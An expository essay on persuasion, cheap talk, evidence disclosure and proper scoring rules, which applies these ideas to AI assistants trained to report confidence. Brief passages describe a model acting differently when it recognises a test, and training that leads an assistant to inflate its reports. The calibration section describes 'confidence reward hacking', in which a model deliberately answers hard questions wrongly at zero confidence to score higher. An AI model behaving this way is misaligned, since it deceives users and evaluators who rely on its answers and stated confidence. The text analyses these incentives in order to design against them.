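The theorem assumes that states and actions each lie on a scale and that payoffs are smooth. At every belief, the person's expected utility must rise to a single peak inside the scale and then fall, and the person must want a higher action in a higher state. The adviser must always prefer higher actions. The lobbyist can violate this last assumption. With α = 0.6 and a target of 1.5, the lobbyist's ideal policy in state 0 is 0.6, so the lobbyist would not want a policy higher than that. However, Kolotilin and colleagues note that this assumption is unnecessary when the person chooses the expected state, as the politician does.

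Checking pairs is enough because, under these assumptions, any message that merges three or more states can be replaced by several messages that each merge at most two and all lead to the same action. An earlier version, *Persuasion and Matching* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2023), shows that checking pairs can fail when actions don't lie on a scale. A ruler has three castles, one of them undefended, and an enemy can attack any two. If the ruler reveals that the undefended castle is one of a particular two, the enemy attacks both and wins, just as if the ruler had named it. Merging any pair is therefore no better for the ruler than full disclosure, so every pair passes the test. Yet the ruler does better by saying nothing, since the enemy then wins only two times in three.

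The lobbyist's gain from separating two states is (2α − 1)ρ(1 − ρ)(*x*₂ − *x*₁)². This is never negative if α is at least 1/2 and always negative if α is smaller, so the pairwise test gives the same threshold as before.

Applying this test usually means working out the person's response to every possible mixture of two states. *On the Optimality of Full Disclosure* (Catonini and Stepanov, 2023) gives a test that uses only the two utility functions. Let *U*′ and *V*′ be the extra utility that the person and the adviser get from a slightly higher action, and let *U*″ be the rate at which *U*′ changes as the action rises. Suppose the person would prefer an action lower than *a*₁ in one state and higher than *a*₂ in another, where *a*₂ is higher than *a*₁. Full disclosure is optimal if, for all such states and actions, the ratio *V*′/(−*U*″) is at least as large at *a*₂ in the second state as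 at *a*₁ in the first.

Revealing the truth lets the person do less where they were doing too much and more where they were doing too little. The adviser gains on balance if a higher action is worth more to the adviser when the person wants to raise it than when the person wants to lower it. Dividing by −*U*″ accounts for how far the action will move, since it moves further when the person's utility has a flatter peak. The test requires that states and actions lie on a scale, and that the person's utility is concave in the action and peaks inside the scale in every state. The adviser's payoff only needs to be smooth enough. Unlike the pairwise theorem, this one doesn't require the person to want higher actions in higher states.

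For the lobbyist, the ratio is αω + (1 − α)*t* − *a*, and the condition becomes

*a*₂ − *a*₁ ≤ α(ω₂ − ω₁).

The politician wants less than *a*₁ in state ω₁ and more than *a*₂ in state ω₂, so ω₁ < *a*₁ < *a*₂ < ω₂. The gap between the states is always wider than the gap between the actions, but the difference can be arbitrarily small, so the condition holds in every case only if α is at least 1. With α = 0.75, it fails for actions of 0.4 and 0.6 and states of 0.39 and 0.61, because 0.2 is greater than 0.75 × 0.22 = 0.165. Yet a lobbyist with α = 0.75 would disclose everything, so passing the ratio test is sufficient but not necessary for full disclosure to be optimal. Catonini and Stepanov's separate test for when full disclosure is not optimal identifies only the lobbyist with α = 0. Neither test is conclusive for values strictly between 0 and 1.

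The adviser with a constant push passes the ratio test, because the condition reduces to ω₁ − *a*₁ ≤ ω₂ − *a*₂, which always holds. Older sufficient conditions did not cover this case because they required the adviser's payoff to be convex in the action.

Catonini and Stepanov's main application is a manager who knows how productive a worker's effort will be and splits the output with the worker in a fixed proportion. Their interests conflict because the worker alone bears the cost of effort. Suppose the manager is risk-neutral. If the worker is only mildly risk-averse, the test shows that full disclosure is optimal. If the worker is more risk-averse than someone with logarithmic utility, good news about productivity makes them work less, since they can reach a comfortable income with less effort. Full disclosure is then no longer optimal.

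In a numerical example of their model, output is productivity times the square root of effort and is shared equally, and the worker's relative risk aversion is 2. Productivity is equally likely to be 1 or 8. A worker who knows it chooses effort of 1 when productivity is 1 and 1/4 when it is 8, so average output is 2.5. A worker who doesn't know it chooses effort of about 0.68 in both cases, and average output is about 3.7. The manager therefore prefers to say nothing, despite owning half the output.

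### A constant push without commitment

Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that the lobbyist in their example commissions either a fully revealing study or none, whereas real industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. They suggest this may be because the audience is not fully rational, the payoffs differ from those in the example, or lobbyists cannot commit to reporting the results faithfully.

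When the adviser always wants an action a fixed amount above the client's ideal, it matters a great deal whether the adviser can commit in advance to a rule for what to report. Suppose the state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the client wants an action equal to the state, and the adviser wants an action 1/20 higher. An adviser who can commit discloses everything. An adviser who can only talk would report 0.55 when the truth was 0.50 if the client believed every number. A client who expects this will discount the number, so the adviser cannot credibly report the exact state.

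The adviser can only use the interval reports that Sobel and Crawford described, and the client responds to each interval by choosing its midpoint. At the boundary between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two midpoints, since otherwise an adviser who observed a value just on one side would report the interval on the other. The adviser's ideal choice there is 1/20 above the boundary, so the two midpoints must be equally far from that point. Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 1/5.

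Three intervals are possible, with lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, which puts the cuts at 2/15 and 7/15. Four are impossible because even if the first had no length, the others would need lengths of 1/5, 2/5 and 3/5, which add up to more than 1. Low reports are more precise because they go against the adviser's interest. With a bias of 1/4 or more, not even two intervals fit, and the adviser conveys no information.

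The adviser is also worse off. If it could commit to full disclosure, its expected loss would be the square of 1/20, or 0.0025. With three intervals, its expected loss is about 0.0184, more than seven times as large, and the client's is about 0.0159.

This is consistent with Kamenica and Lin's result that, when full disclosure is best for an adviser who can commit, an adviser who can only talk does equally well, because their result assumes finitely many states and actions. If the client could choose only whole percentages, an adviser with commitment could send the message "51%" in a few 50% cases without changing the client's response to it. An adviser who wants higher actions would gain from that, so full disclosure would not be optimal. On a continuous scale, each added 50% case lowers the client's response to "51%" a little, and the gain disappears.

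Cheap talk can also give a well-meaning third party a reason to withhold information. Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, study a firm that assesses an employee's potential and decides how much of the result to share with the employee and the manager. The employee then tells the manager about a project, hoping for a more ambitious assignment. A good assessment makes the employee keener on ambitious work and so less credible about the project. Full disclosure is optimal when the conflict between employee and manager is small, because they still communicate well, and when it is large, because they would not communicate anyway. When the conflict is intermediate, the firm may do better to withhold some of the assessment, even if it wants exactly what the manager wants.

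### Evidence and scepticism

The worst problems of cheap talk disappear if the adviser has verifiable evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Grossman and Milgrom with starting this line of work, and their unravelling argument proceeds in steps when there are more than two states. Suppose a fund's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, a client invests in proportion to the expected quality, and the adviser always wants the client to invest more. If every adviser stayed silent, the client would expect a quality of 3, so an adviser with a 4 or 5 would rather prove it. The client would then take silence to mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so an adviser with a 3 would also prove it. Silence would then leave only 1 or 2, and an adviser with a 2 would prove it too. Only an adviser with the worst fund has no reason to speak, so the client can infer from silence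 that the quality is 1.

Each step depends on the client drawing the right conclusion from silence and investing more whenever the expected quality rises. If the client can only buy or not buy, the adviser may be free to be vague, as Titova and Zhang's example showed. The client must also know that the adviser has the evidence. A literature that began with Dye in 1985 drops this assumption, and *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* extends that literature. If quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and half of all advisers have no evidence, an adviser who has some will hide any quality below about 0.41. A client who hears nothing then expects that same quality, because the client cannot tell an adviser who is hiding something from one who has no evidence.

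Unravelling also depends on the client knowing which way the adviser leans. The client in the example can safely assume the worst. Suppose instead that the adviser wants every client in the same balanced portfolio, which a client with no information would choose anyway. The adviser then gets the preferred outcome by staying silent, whatever the facts are, and has no reason to prove anything. Suspicion doesn't help the client, because the hidden facts might equally call for more risk or less.

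In the lobbyist example, whether full disclosure is optimal depends heavily on the form of communication. With a target of 3 and either value of α used above, the lobbyist's ideal policy is above 1 in every state, so they always want the policy as high as possible.

| Weight on the truth (target 3) | Commitment | Cheap talk | Verifiable evidence already in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Nothing disclosed | Nothing disclosed | Everything disclosed |
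| 0.6 | Everything disclosed | Nothing disclosed | Everything disclosed |

Commitment helps the politician in one row of the table and hurts them in the other. A lobbyist with α = 0.4 would like to promise silence, but once the politician knows the lobbyist has evidence, silence looks like bad news. The lobbyist can avoid this by publicly declining to commission a study. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the politician can see which study the lobbyist chose, and the lobbyist can hide results but not fake them, the outcomes are the same as under full commitment.

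Disclosure can also change when the person being advised makes a commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite 1991 work by Melumad and Shibano in which the politician commits in advance to a response to each message. With the same preferences as in the lobbyist example, the location of the target then does affect how much the lobbyist reveals. If both sides can commit and there is one action the adviser always likes least, full disclosure is an equilibrium. For example, a client facing a commission-only salesperson would announce that they will not buy unless the salesperson removes all doubt.

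### How much commitment an adviser needs

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* separates commitment into three parts: the person sees which investigations the adviser makes, the adviser reports all the results, and the adviser cannot falsify them. It then drops the first two, so the adviser privately runs as many studies as circumstances allow and shows only the ones it likes. The adviser can still get the same payoff as under full commitment if at least one study is always possible and the person has some response that, in every state, is no better for the adviser than the actions the commitment policy leads to.

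In the paper's main example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the client will adopt it only if at least 75% sure that it is good. Suppose that after each study the adviser has an even chance of being able to run another. Studies of a good product are always favourable, and one in five studies of a bad product is too. A client who took one favourable study at face value would believe the product is good with probability 5/6. But an adviser who keeps running studies until one is favourable, whenever another is possible, will get a favourable study for a third of bad products, and a client who allows for this arrives at exactly 3/4. The adviser gets the same result as with commitment by using studies that are individually more reliable than they would otherwise need to be.

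*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* is less favourable to the adviser, partly because it uses a stricter notion of equilibrium. The adviser commits to one public study and may then run others in secret. Secrecy matters only if the client doesn't know how many extra studies are possible. If the client knew the limit was three, the adviser could run three uninformative ones and show them all to prove that nothing was hidden. The paper's motivating case is drug companies that conceal or delay trial results. It cites DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, who found that only 40.9% of the 4,209 trials with results due to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

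The paper shows that when the adviser's payoff depends only on the client's action, every equilibrium gives the adviser at least the payoff from full disclosure and at most the payoff from commitment. If full disclosure is already the best policy under commitment, these two payoffs are equal, so the client's suspicions don't lower the adviser's payoff. Secret studies therefore hurt only advisers whose best policy under commitment was to withhold something. This result requires that nobody can fake a study's findings, a condition that did not hold for the adviser with the constant push of 1/20.

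### Whether fixed weights amount to commitment

The first requirement of commitment is a disclosure policy fixed in advance, and a deployed AI model with fixed weights meets it more literally than any salesperson. A disclosure policy is a rule that gives the probability of each answer to each question, and the model's weights, together with the prompt and sampling settings, determine those probabilities. The model cannot change its weights during a conversation when a different answer would be more rewarding in one user's case.

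The second requirement, that the person knows the policy, is harder to meet. Nobody can determine a model's disclosure policy by inspecting its weights. Testers can estimate the policy by asking many questions whose answers they know. But the company that deploys the model can change the hidden instructions or switch to a new version, and a model that recognizes a test may answer differently in ordinary use. Kamenica and Gentzkow's registered drug trials work as commitments because the design is public and outsiders can check the results against it. The nearest equivalent for an assistant would be a published policy on what it discloses, along with independent tests that use the same model and instructions as the version users receive.

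A fixed rule can still be uninformative, as when a model always recommends the sponsor's product. Whether training produces an informative rule depends largely on how it treats the user's response. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for actions 0.05 above the user's best action, and trains it on simulated users who take its numbers at face value. The assistant will learn to report 0.55 when the truth is 0.50. If real users learn to subtract 0.05 and the developer retrains the assistant on their new behaviour, it will learn to report 0.60. With repeated retraining, the reports eventually bunch at the top of the scale and stop carrying information. Although the weights are fixed in every release, the assistant ends up like an adviser who can't commit to a reporting rule, because each round of training searches for the best answer in each state while treating the user's interpretation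 as fixed.

A developer could instead wait until users have learned how to interpret each model, then compare whole models by their results. The developer would then be choosing the way an adviser with commitment does. Under the same reward, no model would score higher than one that reported the state exactly.

Assistants that search the web before answering can also disclose selectively. Links to sources let the user verify what the assistant cites, which supplies the third part of commitment, but they don't show how many other pages the assistant read and left out. A complete log of searches and pages read would supply the first part and let the user check the second, though only for users willing to read it.

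## Paying for accurate forecasts

A share in the client's outcome rewards the adviser for good decisions. A client can also pay for the information itself, by asking the adviser for a probability and paying more the closer it is to the truth. This suits an adviser who knows more than the client but isn't certain of the truth. Suppose the adviser has studied the product and believes there is a 0.3 probability that it suits the client. Suppose also that the truth comes out whether or not the client buys, since forecasts about the results of an action need different rules when the action might not be taken.

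A *scoring rule* sets the adviser's payment for every combination of forecast and result. It is *proper* if the adviser maximizes their expected pay by reporting the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if reporting anything else lowers their expected pay.

### Rules that make honesty pay

The most obvious rule isn't proper. Suppose the adviser reports a probability *r* that the product will suit the client, who pays *r* if it does and 1 − *r* if it doesn't. An adviser who thinks the probability is 0.3 expects to receive 0.3*r* + 0.7(1 − *r*) = 0.7 − 0.4*r*, which is highest when *r* is 0. In general, the adviser does best by reporting 0 if they think the probability is below one half and 1 if they think it is above.

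The *quadratic rule*, or Brier score, pays 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the product suits and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. For an adviser with belief *p*, the expected payment works out as

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

The adviser controls only the last term, which is zero when *r* = *p* and negative otherwise. The *logarithmic rule* pays ln *r* if the product suits and ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't. The expected payment is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), whose slope in *r* is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*). The slope is positive below *r* = *p* and negative above it, so again only an honest report maximizes the expected payment.

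| Report, when the belief is 0.3 | Linear rule | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −∞ |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |

The logarithmic payments are negative, but adding a constant to them doesn't change the adviser's choice. The infinite loss is a bigger problem, because no contract can impose it.

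### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line when plotted against the adviser's belief. Under a proper rule, the line for a report of 0.3 is the highest at a belief of 0.3, and the same holds for every other report. The best expected score, *G*(*p*), therefore follows the upper edge of these lines, which makes it convex, like the client's V.

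The construction also works in reverse, so any convex curve on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a payment rule. The rule uses the tangent to the curve at the reported probability, and pays the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. The adviser's expected payment is the tangent's height at the probability they believe. An honest report gives a tangent that touches the curve at that point, and no other report can do better because a convex curve never lies below its tangents. If the curve is strictly convex, the rule is strictly proper. For the quadratic rule, the curve is *G*(*p*) = 1 − *p* + *p*². At 0.3 its height is 0.79 and its slope is −0.4, so the tangent's height is 0.51 at 1 and 0.91 at 0, which are the quadratic payments for a report of 0.3. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, credit this representation to McCarthy in 1956,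 Savage in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery in 2007.

If someone scores the client's posterior after the conversation and pays the adviser that score, the adviser's value function is the same curve, *G*. Full disclosure is then optimal under any proper scoring rule, and it is the only optimum under a strictly proper one.

### Scores and decisions

Chen and Waggoner prove that a client can turn any decision into a proper scoring rule by paying the adviser whatever the client would earn from the action that is best according to the forecast. The adviser then wants the client to take the action that is best given the adviser's true belief, and an honest report leads to that action. In the sales example, the adviser would receive 1 for a forecast of 0.5 or more if the product suits, and 1 for a lower forecast if it doesn't. A full share in the client's payoff is therefore a proper scoring rule,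 as long as the client acts on the forecast. It isn't strictly proper, because reports of 0.1 and 0.3 both lead the client to decline.

The quadratic rule also corresponds to a decision problem, but with many clients. Suppose a client with threshold *t* gains 1 − *t* from buying a suitable product and loses *t* from buying an unsuitable one. The client therefore buys if the forecast is at least *t*. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecast of *r* gives these clients an average payoff of *r* − *r*²/2 when the product suits and −*r*²/2 when it doesn't. Doubling these figures, and adding 1 when the product doesn't suit, gives the quadratic score. An adviser paid by that score has a reason to distinguish 0.1 from 0.3 because the imagined clients with thresholds between those values would buy at the higher forecast but not at the lower one.

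### When the adviser has a stake in the decision

Suppose the client buys whenever the forecast is at least 0.5, and the adviser earns a bonus *b* on a sale as well as *s* times the quadratic score. If the adviser believes the probability is 0.3, the cheapest lie that produces a sale is a report of 0.5. This lowers the expected score from 0.79 to 0.75, which costs the adviser 0.04*s*, so the adviser lies if *b* is greater than 0.04*s*. With a $10 bonus, *s* must be at least $250 to remove the incentive to lie.

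That is enough at a belief of 0.3, but no finite *s* is enough at every belief. At a belief *p* below 0.5, the lie costs the adviser *s*(0.5 − *p*)², so the adviser lies whenever *p* is within √(*b*/*s*) of the threshold. A $10 bonus and an *s* of $1,000 produce lies at beliefs between 0.4 and 0.5. Multiplying *s* by 100 makes this band ten times narrower. The remaining lies do less harm, though, because a client who wrongly buys at belief *p* loses 1 − 2*p*, which is at most 0.2 in the wider band and 0.02 in the narrower one.

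A client who knows the size of the bonus can offset it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposed a *compensation function*, which pays a proper score minus whatever the adviser gains from the decision taken. Here the client would pay the score, minus *b* if the client buys, so the deduction cancels the bonus and the adviser is left with only the score. Boutilier proved that every payment that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form. The client can keep the buying threshold secret, provided the adviser can later check whether the client bought.

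The adviser may refuse these terms. If the bonus is $100 and the score pays at most $50, an adviser whose forecast leads to a sale owes the client at least $50. An adviser who expects the client to buy anyway would rather say nothing and keep the bonus. To guarantee participation whatever the adviser expects, the bonus and the client's payment together must be at least what the adviser would earn from its favourite decision. The cheapest way to do that here is to pay $100 when the client declines and nothing when the client buys. The commission then becomes a flat fee that the adviser earns whatever it forecasts, so the client must add a small strictly proper score to make honesty the adviser's only optimal choice. Boutilier concludes that a decision maker should prefer experts whose interests are well aligned or whose stakes are small, unless it can require the forecast, as an employer can.

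The deduction helps even when the client knows the stake only roughly. With an *s* of $1,000, an adviser who stands to gain a $100 bonus would lie at beliefs up to 0.32 below the threshold. If the client deducts $95, the stake falls to $5 and that distance to 0.07. Boutilier gives general bounds of this kind and suggests making the score most sensitive near the thresholds where the decision changes, since lies elsewhere don't affect the client.

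In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) study advisers who have their own stakes in the client's decision, which the client doesn't know about. In their example, a city asks climate scientists about flood risk before it builds barriers. One scientist may own property that the barriers would devalue, and another may have ties to a construction company. Wüthrich, York and Parkes prove that if the city's ideal decision depends on the scientists' beliefs at all, no scheme with a finite budget can guarantee that decision.

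The cost of exaggerating a forecast grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain grows in proportion to it, so a small enough exaggeration always benefits the scientist. Suppose the city spends ℓ times one scientist's forecast, and the scientist gains *C* for each unit spent. A scientist who believes *p* reports the *r* that maximizes *C*ℓ*r* − *s*(*r* − *p*)², which is *r* = *p* + *C*ℓ/(2*s*), so the city spends *C*ℓ²/(2*s*) too much. The city can subtract the exaggeration only if it knows *C*, and even then not where forecasts bunch at the top of the scale.

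Wüthrich and colleagues give a general lower bound with the same structure. The distortion is at least the scientists' total stakes divided by the city's budget, times a measure of how sharply the decision responds to beliefs. That measure is roughly ℓ²/*n* if the city averages *n* forecasts. Their mechanism concentrates payments where the decision is most sensitive to beliefs and comes close to the bound for a family of decision rules. Consulting more scientists on the same budget also reduces the distortion, but gives each of them less reason to work on the forecast.

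Bribes are easier to defeat than private stakes. A builder who offers a scientist a percentage of the city's spending has to pay it on the whole amount, including what the city would have spent anyway, but gains only from the extra spending. If the city always spends something and its budget for payments is large enough, bribery isn't worthwhile for the builder and the city can make exactly the decision it wanted.

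### Rewarding the work behind a forecast

A proper scoring rule gives advisers a reason to report what they know, but it may not give them enough reason to learn more. Research raises an adviser's average score by replacing the prior with better-informed beliefs, and the adviser does it only if this gain outweighs the effort. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) applies the same test to risk-averse advisers, replacing each uncertain payment with the guaranteed sum the adviser values equally.

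Suppose the client pays $1,000 times the quadratic score, and the adviser has a prior of 0.3. Without research, the adviser reports 0.3 and expects $790. Research that reveals the outcome raises the expected payment to $1,000, so it is worth $210 to the adviser. Research that moves the probability to either 0.2 or 0.4, with equal chances, raises the expected payment only to $800, a gain of $10. If this research costs $50, the adviser skips it and honestly reports 0.3.

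*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the rule that rewards effort most when no payment can exceed a fixed maximum. For a yes-or-no event, the best curve *G* is a V with its point at the prior. In the example, the adviser in effect says only whether the probability is above or below the prior of 0.3. "Above" earns $1,000 if the product suits, and "below" earns about $429 if it doesn't. An adviser who has done no research expects $300 either way. The research that was worth $10 under the quadratic rule is now worth $71, although the client pays much less on average.

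In exchange, the client gets a cruder forecast, since beliefs of 0.4 and 0.9 now lead to the same payment. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this with almost no loss in the incentive for effort. It is harder to deal with the fact that the V has to be centered at the prior, which the client may not know. If the best rule's reward for effort is a fraction *c* of the maximum payment, the quadratic rule guarantees only a fraction *c*². But Li and colleagues also show that no rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32 times what the quadratic rule does. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) gives further support for the familiar rules, showing that the quadratic rule is best for effort in some cases and the logarithmic rule in others.

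The difference grows when the adviser has many questions to research. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, each with a starting probability of 0.5, and research has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the answer to each. If the client pays the average of ten V-shaped scores, each with a maximum of $1,000, the research is worth $50 to the adviser. If the adviser can instead choose afterwards which question to be scored on, the research is worth about $326, because it has a 65% chance of revealing at least one answer. Li and colleagues recommend rules of this kind for students who grade each other's work. Their drawback for disclosure is that the adviser gains nothing by sharing what it knows about the nine questions that don't count.

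Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition*, model an adviser with several possible levels of effort and a client who weighs better decisions against the payments. They prove that some proper rule is always among the client's best, so the client doesn't have to give up honesty to get effort. If the client doesn't know what research costs the adviser, the paper's algorithm learns a good rule through repeated dealings, assuming that the adviser never misleads the client in one round to get better terms in the next.

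### Training language models to state their confidence

Developers often train reasoning models on questions with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward encourages guessing and gives the model no reason to report doubt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that such training improved the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, but also made it more overconfident, raising its average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

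In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and added a quadratic score to the reward. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If an answer is correct with probability *p*, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating *q* = *p*, which gives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

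The balance between the two parts matters because a model rewarded on the quadratic score alone could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. The figures below compare an honest attempt with this kind of sabotage, which always earns 0.

| Reward | Honest attempt, 40% likely to be correct | Honest attempt, 80% likely to be correct |
|---|---|---|
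| Correctness only | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Quadratic score only | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Correctness plus quadratic score | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Correctness plus twice the quadratic score | −0.08 | 0.48 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.27 | 0.30 |

With the last two rewards, the model gains by sabotaging its answers to only the harder questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). They observed it in training on practical datasets, and show that a proper reward avoids it if, at confidence near zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The quadratic score therefore avoids it only if it is weighted no more heavily than correctness.

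Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a reading test, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct. On the original HotpotQA, the model had a calibration error of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0% after ordinary training, compared with 0.03 and 62.1% when the quadratic term was added. For models trained on mathematics, the term reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Instructing the ordinary HotpotQA model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error only to 0.34.

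The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. On six other datasets, the HotpotQA model's calibration error was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 after ordinary training but still large for anyone relying on its stated confidence. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

Later work disagrees about the effect on accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that the combined reward noticeably reduced accuracy on competition mathematics. They argue that in an overconfident model, training steps that make correct answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, which makes calibration worse. The combined reward's theoretical optimum is both accurate and well calibrated, so the conflict arises during training. Their method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence.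 It also compares the confidence with the success rate over several attempts at the same question, which is a steadier target than a single result. Calibration error fell from 0.435 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128, and accuracy was 4.3% higher than with the combined reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps a quadratic reward but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

### What a calibrated adviser can leave out

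A calibrated adviser can still withhold information. The commission-only adviser's 60% policy is perfectly calibrated if the adviser attaches a probability of 0.5 to "buy" and 0 to "don't buy", yet that advice is worth nothing to the client. Withholding does lower the quadratic score, which averages 0.85 under this policy and 1 under full disclosure. Auditors should therefore check the whole score as well as the calibration error.

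On HotpotQA, when one correct and one wrong answer from the model with a calibration error of 0.03 were compared, the correct one had the higher confidence only 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The model may lack the information needed to tell the two apart, or it may have that information and fail to express it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests the second possibility directly by predicting correctness from the network's internal activations and comparing the result with the stated confidence.

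Even a perfect score reflects only the claims that were scored. An assistant that correctly gives a fund an 80% chance of beating inflation gets the same score whether or not it mentions the fund's high fees. If the assistant chooses its own claims, the reward of *p*² even favours safe ones such as "This fund could lose money in some years", which is certain to be correct and would get the maximum reward. Damani and colleagues avoided this in the HotpotQA training by requiring answers to match a reference exactly, but a request for advice has no reference answer. A developer could also score forecasts on fees, risks and alternatives, but would first have to know which facts the user needed, and often only the adviser knows that.

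## Paying for advice that will be followed

Ordinary scoring rules set the payment for forecasting an outcome that will be observed whatever the client does. But most advice is about a choice, and the client sees the result of only the option it chooses. If a company builds solar power after its adviser says that wind power would lose money, nobody will ever know whether the adviser was right about wind. A *decision scoring rule* sets the payment for a recommendation and a forecast when the client follows the recommendation and sees only its result.

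The obvious rule, which scores the adviser's forecast for the recommended action like any other forecast, can reward the adviser for recommending a bad action over the best one. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this in *Decision Scoring Rules*, using a form of the quadratic rule that covers any number of outcomes. The adviser gets twice the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities they gave. Suppose the best action leads to one of *m* equally likely outcomes, while another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. An honest forecast scores 2 − 1 = 1 for the bad action and 2/*m* − *m* × (1/*m*)² = 1/*m* for the best action. With ten outcomes, the adviser expects to score 1 by recommending the bad action and 0.1 by recommending the best one.

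Any strictly proper scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike rewards an adviser for forecasting honestly but not for recommending honestly. The adviser's best expected score is lowest when every outcome is equally likely and highest when one outcome is certain, so the adviser earns more by steering the client towards whichever option has the most predictable outcome.

### Asking for a forecast of every option

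The client could instead ask for a forecast of every option and take the one with the best forecast. Othman and Sandholm analysed this arrangement in 2010. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells their example, in which one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the client pays the adviser the logarithmic score. An honest adviser expects ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the adviser instead forecasts 0.2 for the better action and an honest 0.25 for the worse one, the client takes the worse action, so the false forecast is never scored and the adviser expects 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

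Othman and Sandholm proved that if the client always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats outcomes alike avoids this problem. A rule that treats success and failure differently can do better. One example is the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train language models, with the chosen action replacing the model's answer. The adviser forecasts a chance of success *r* and gets 2*r* − *r*² if the action succeeds and −*r*² if it fails. Just as the model did best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly, the adviser does best by steering the client to the action most likely to succeed and forecasting it honestly. The rule gives the adviser no reason to be accurate about the rejected options, as long as they still rank below the chosen one.

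The difficulty returns when several advisers revise a shared forecast in turn and each is paid for how much they improve its score, as in a prediction market. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a case where the current forecast gives solar power a 2/3 chance of profit and wind power a 2/5 chance. The last adviser agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the adviser says so, the company builds wind, and the adviser earns nothing because the wind forecast needed no correction. If the adviser also claims that wind is sure to fail, the company builds solar, and the adviser expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

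Chen and Kash, with various co-authors, found a way to make advisers honest about every option. The client gives each option some chance of being chosen, then divides the score for the chosen option's forecast by that chance. If the company builds wind with probability 0.99 and solar with probability 0.01, the solar forecast counts one time in a hundred, but it counts a hundred times as much. The two factors cancel, so the adviser's expected pay is the same as if the company had tried both options and scored both forecasts, and the adviser gains nothing by steering the choice. Chen and colleagues compare the client to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly only if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

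They also prove that in a market, the client must give every option some chance of being chosen, because an adviser has no reason to be accurate about an option the client will never take. There are exceptions with a single adviser, but they are too rare to be useful.

To keep the adviser honest, the client must sometimes take an option forecast to be bad, perhaps even the worst. Making that less likely raises the largest payment the client may owe, and Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that this payment grows without limit as the chance of any option approaches zero. If the score itself pays at most $100, a client who can afford to pay $10,000 can't reduce any option's chance below 1%, and with ten options will pass over the best one at least 9% of the time. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*,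 describes insurance that moves the financial risk to a third party, but the client still has to take whichever option is drawn.

Few clients could credibly promise to act against advice occasionally to keep the adviser honest. A patient who has just heard that a drug would probably kill them won't accept even a one-in-a-hundred chance of having to take it. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) treats the client's decision rule as itself a choice, and finds that the rule that maximizes the client's welfare removes the adviser's incentive to be honest.

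### What a client can pay for

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore rule out randomizing. The adviser recommends one action and forecasts its result, and the client always follows the recommendation. A decision scoring rule is *proper* if the adviser maximizes expected pay by recommending the action with the highest expected utility for the client and forecasting its result honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive the form every proper rule must take.

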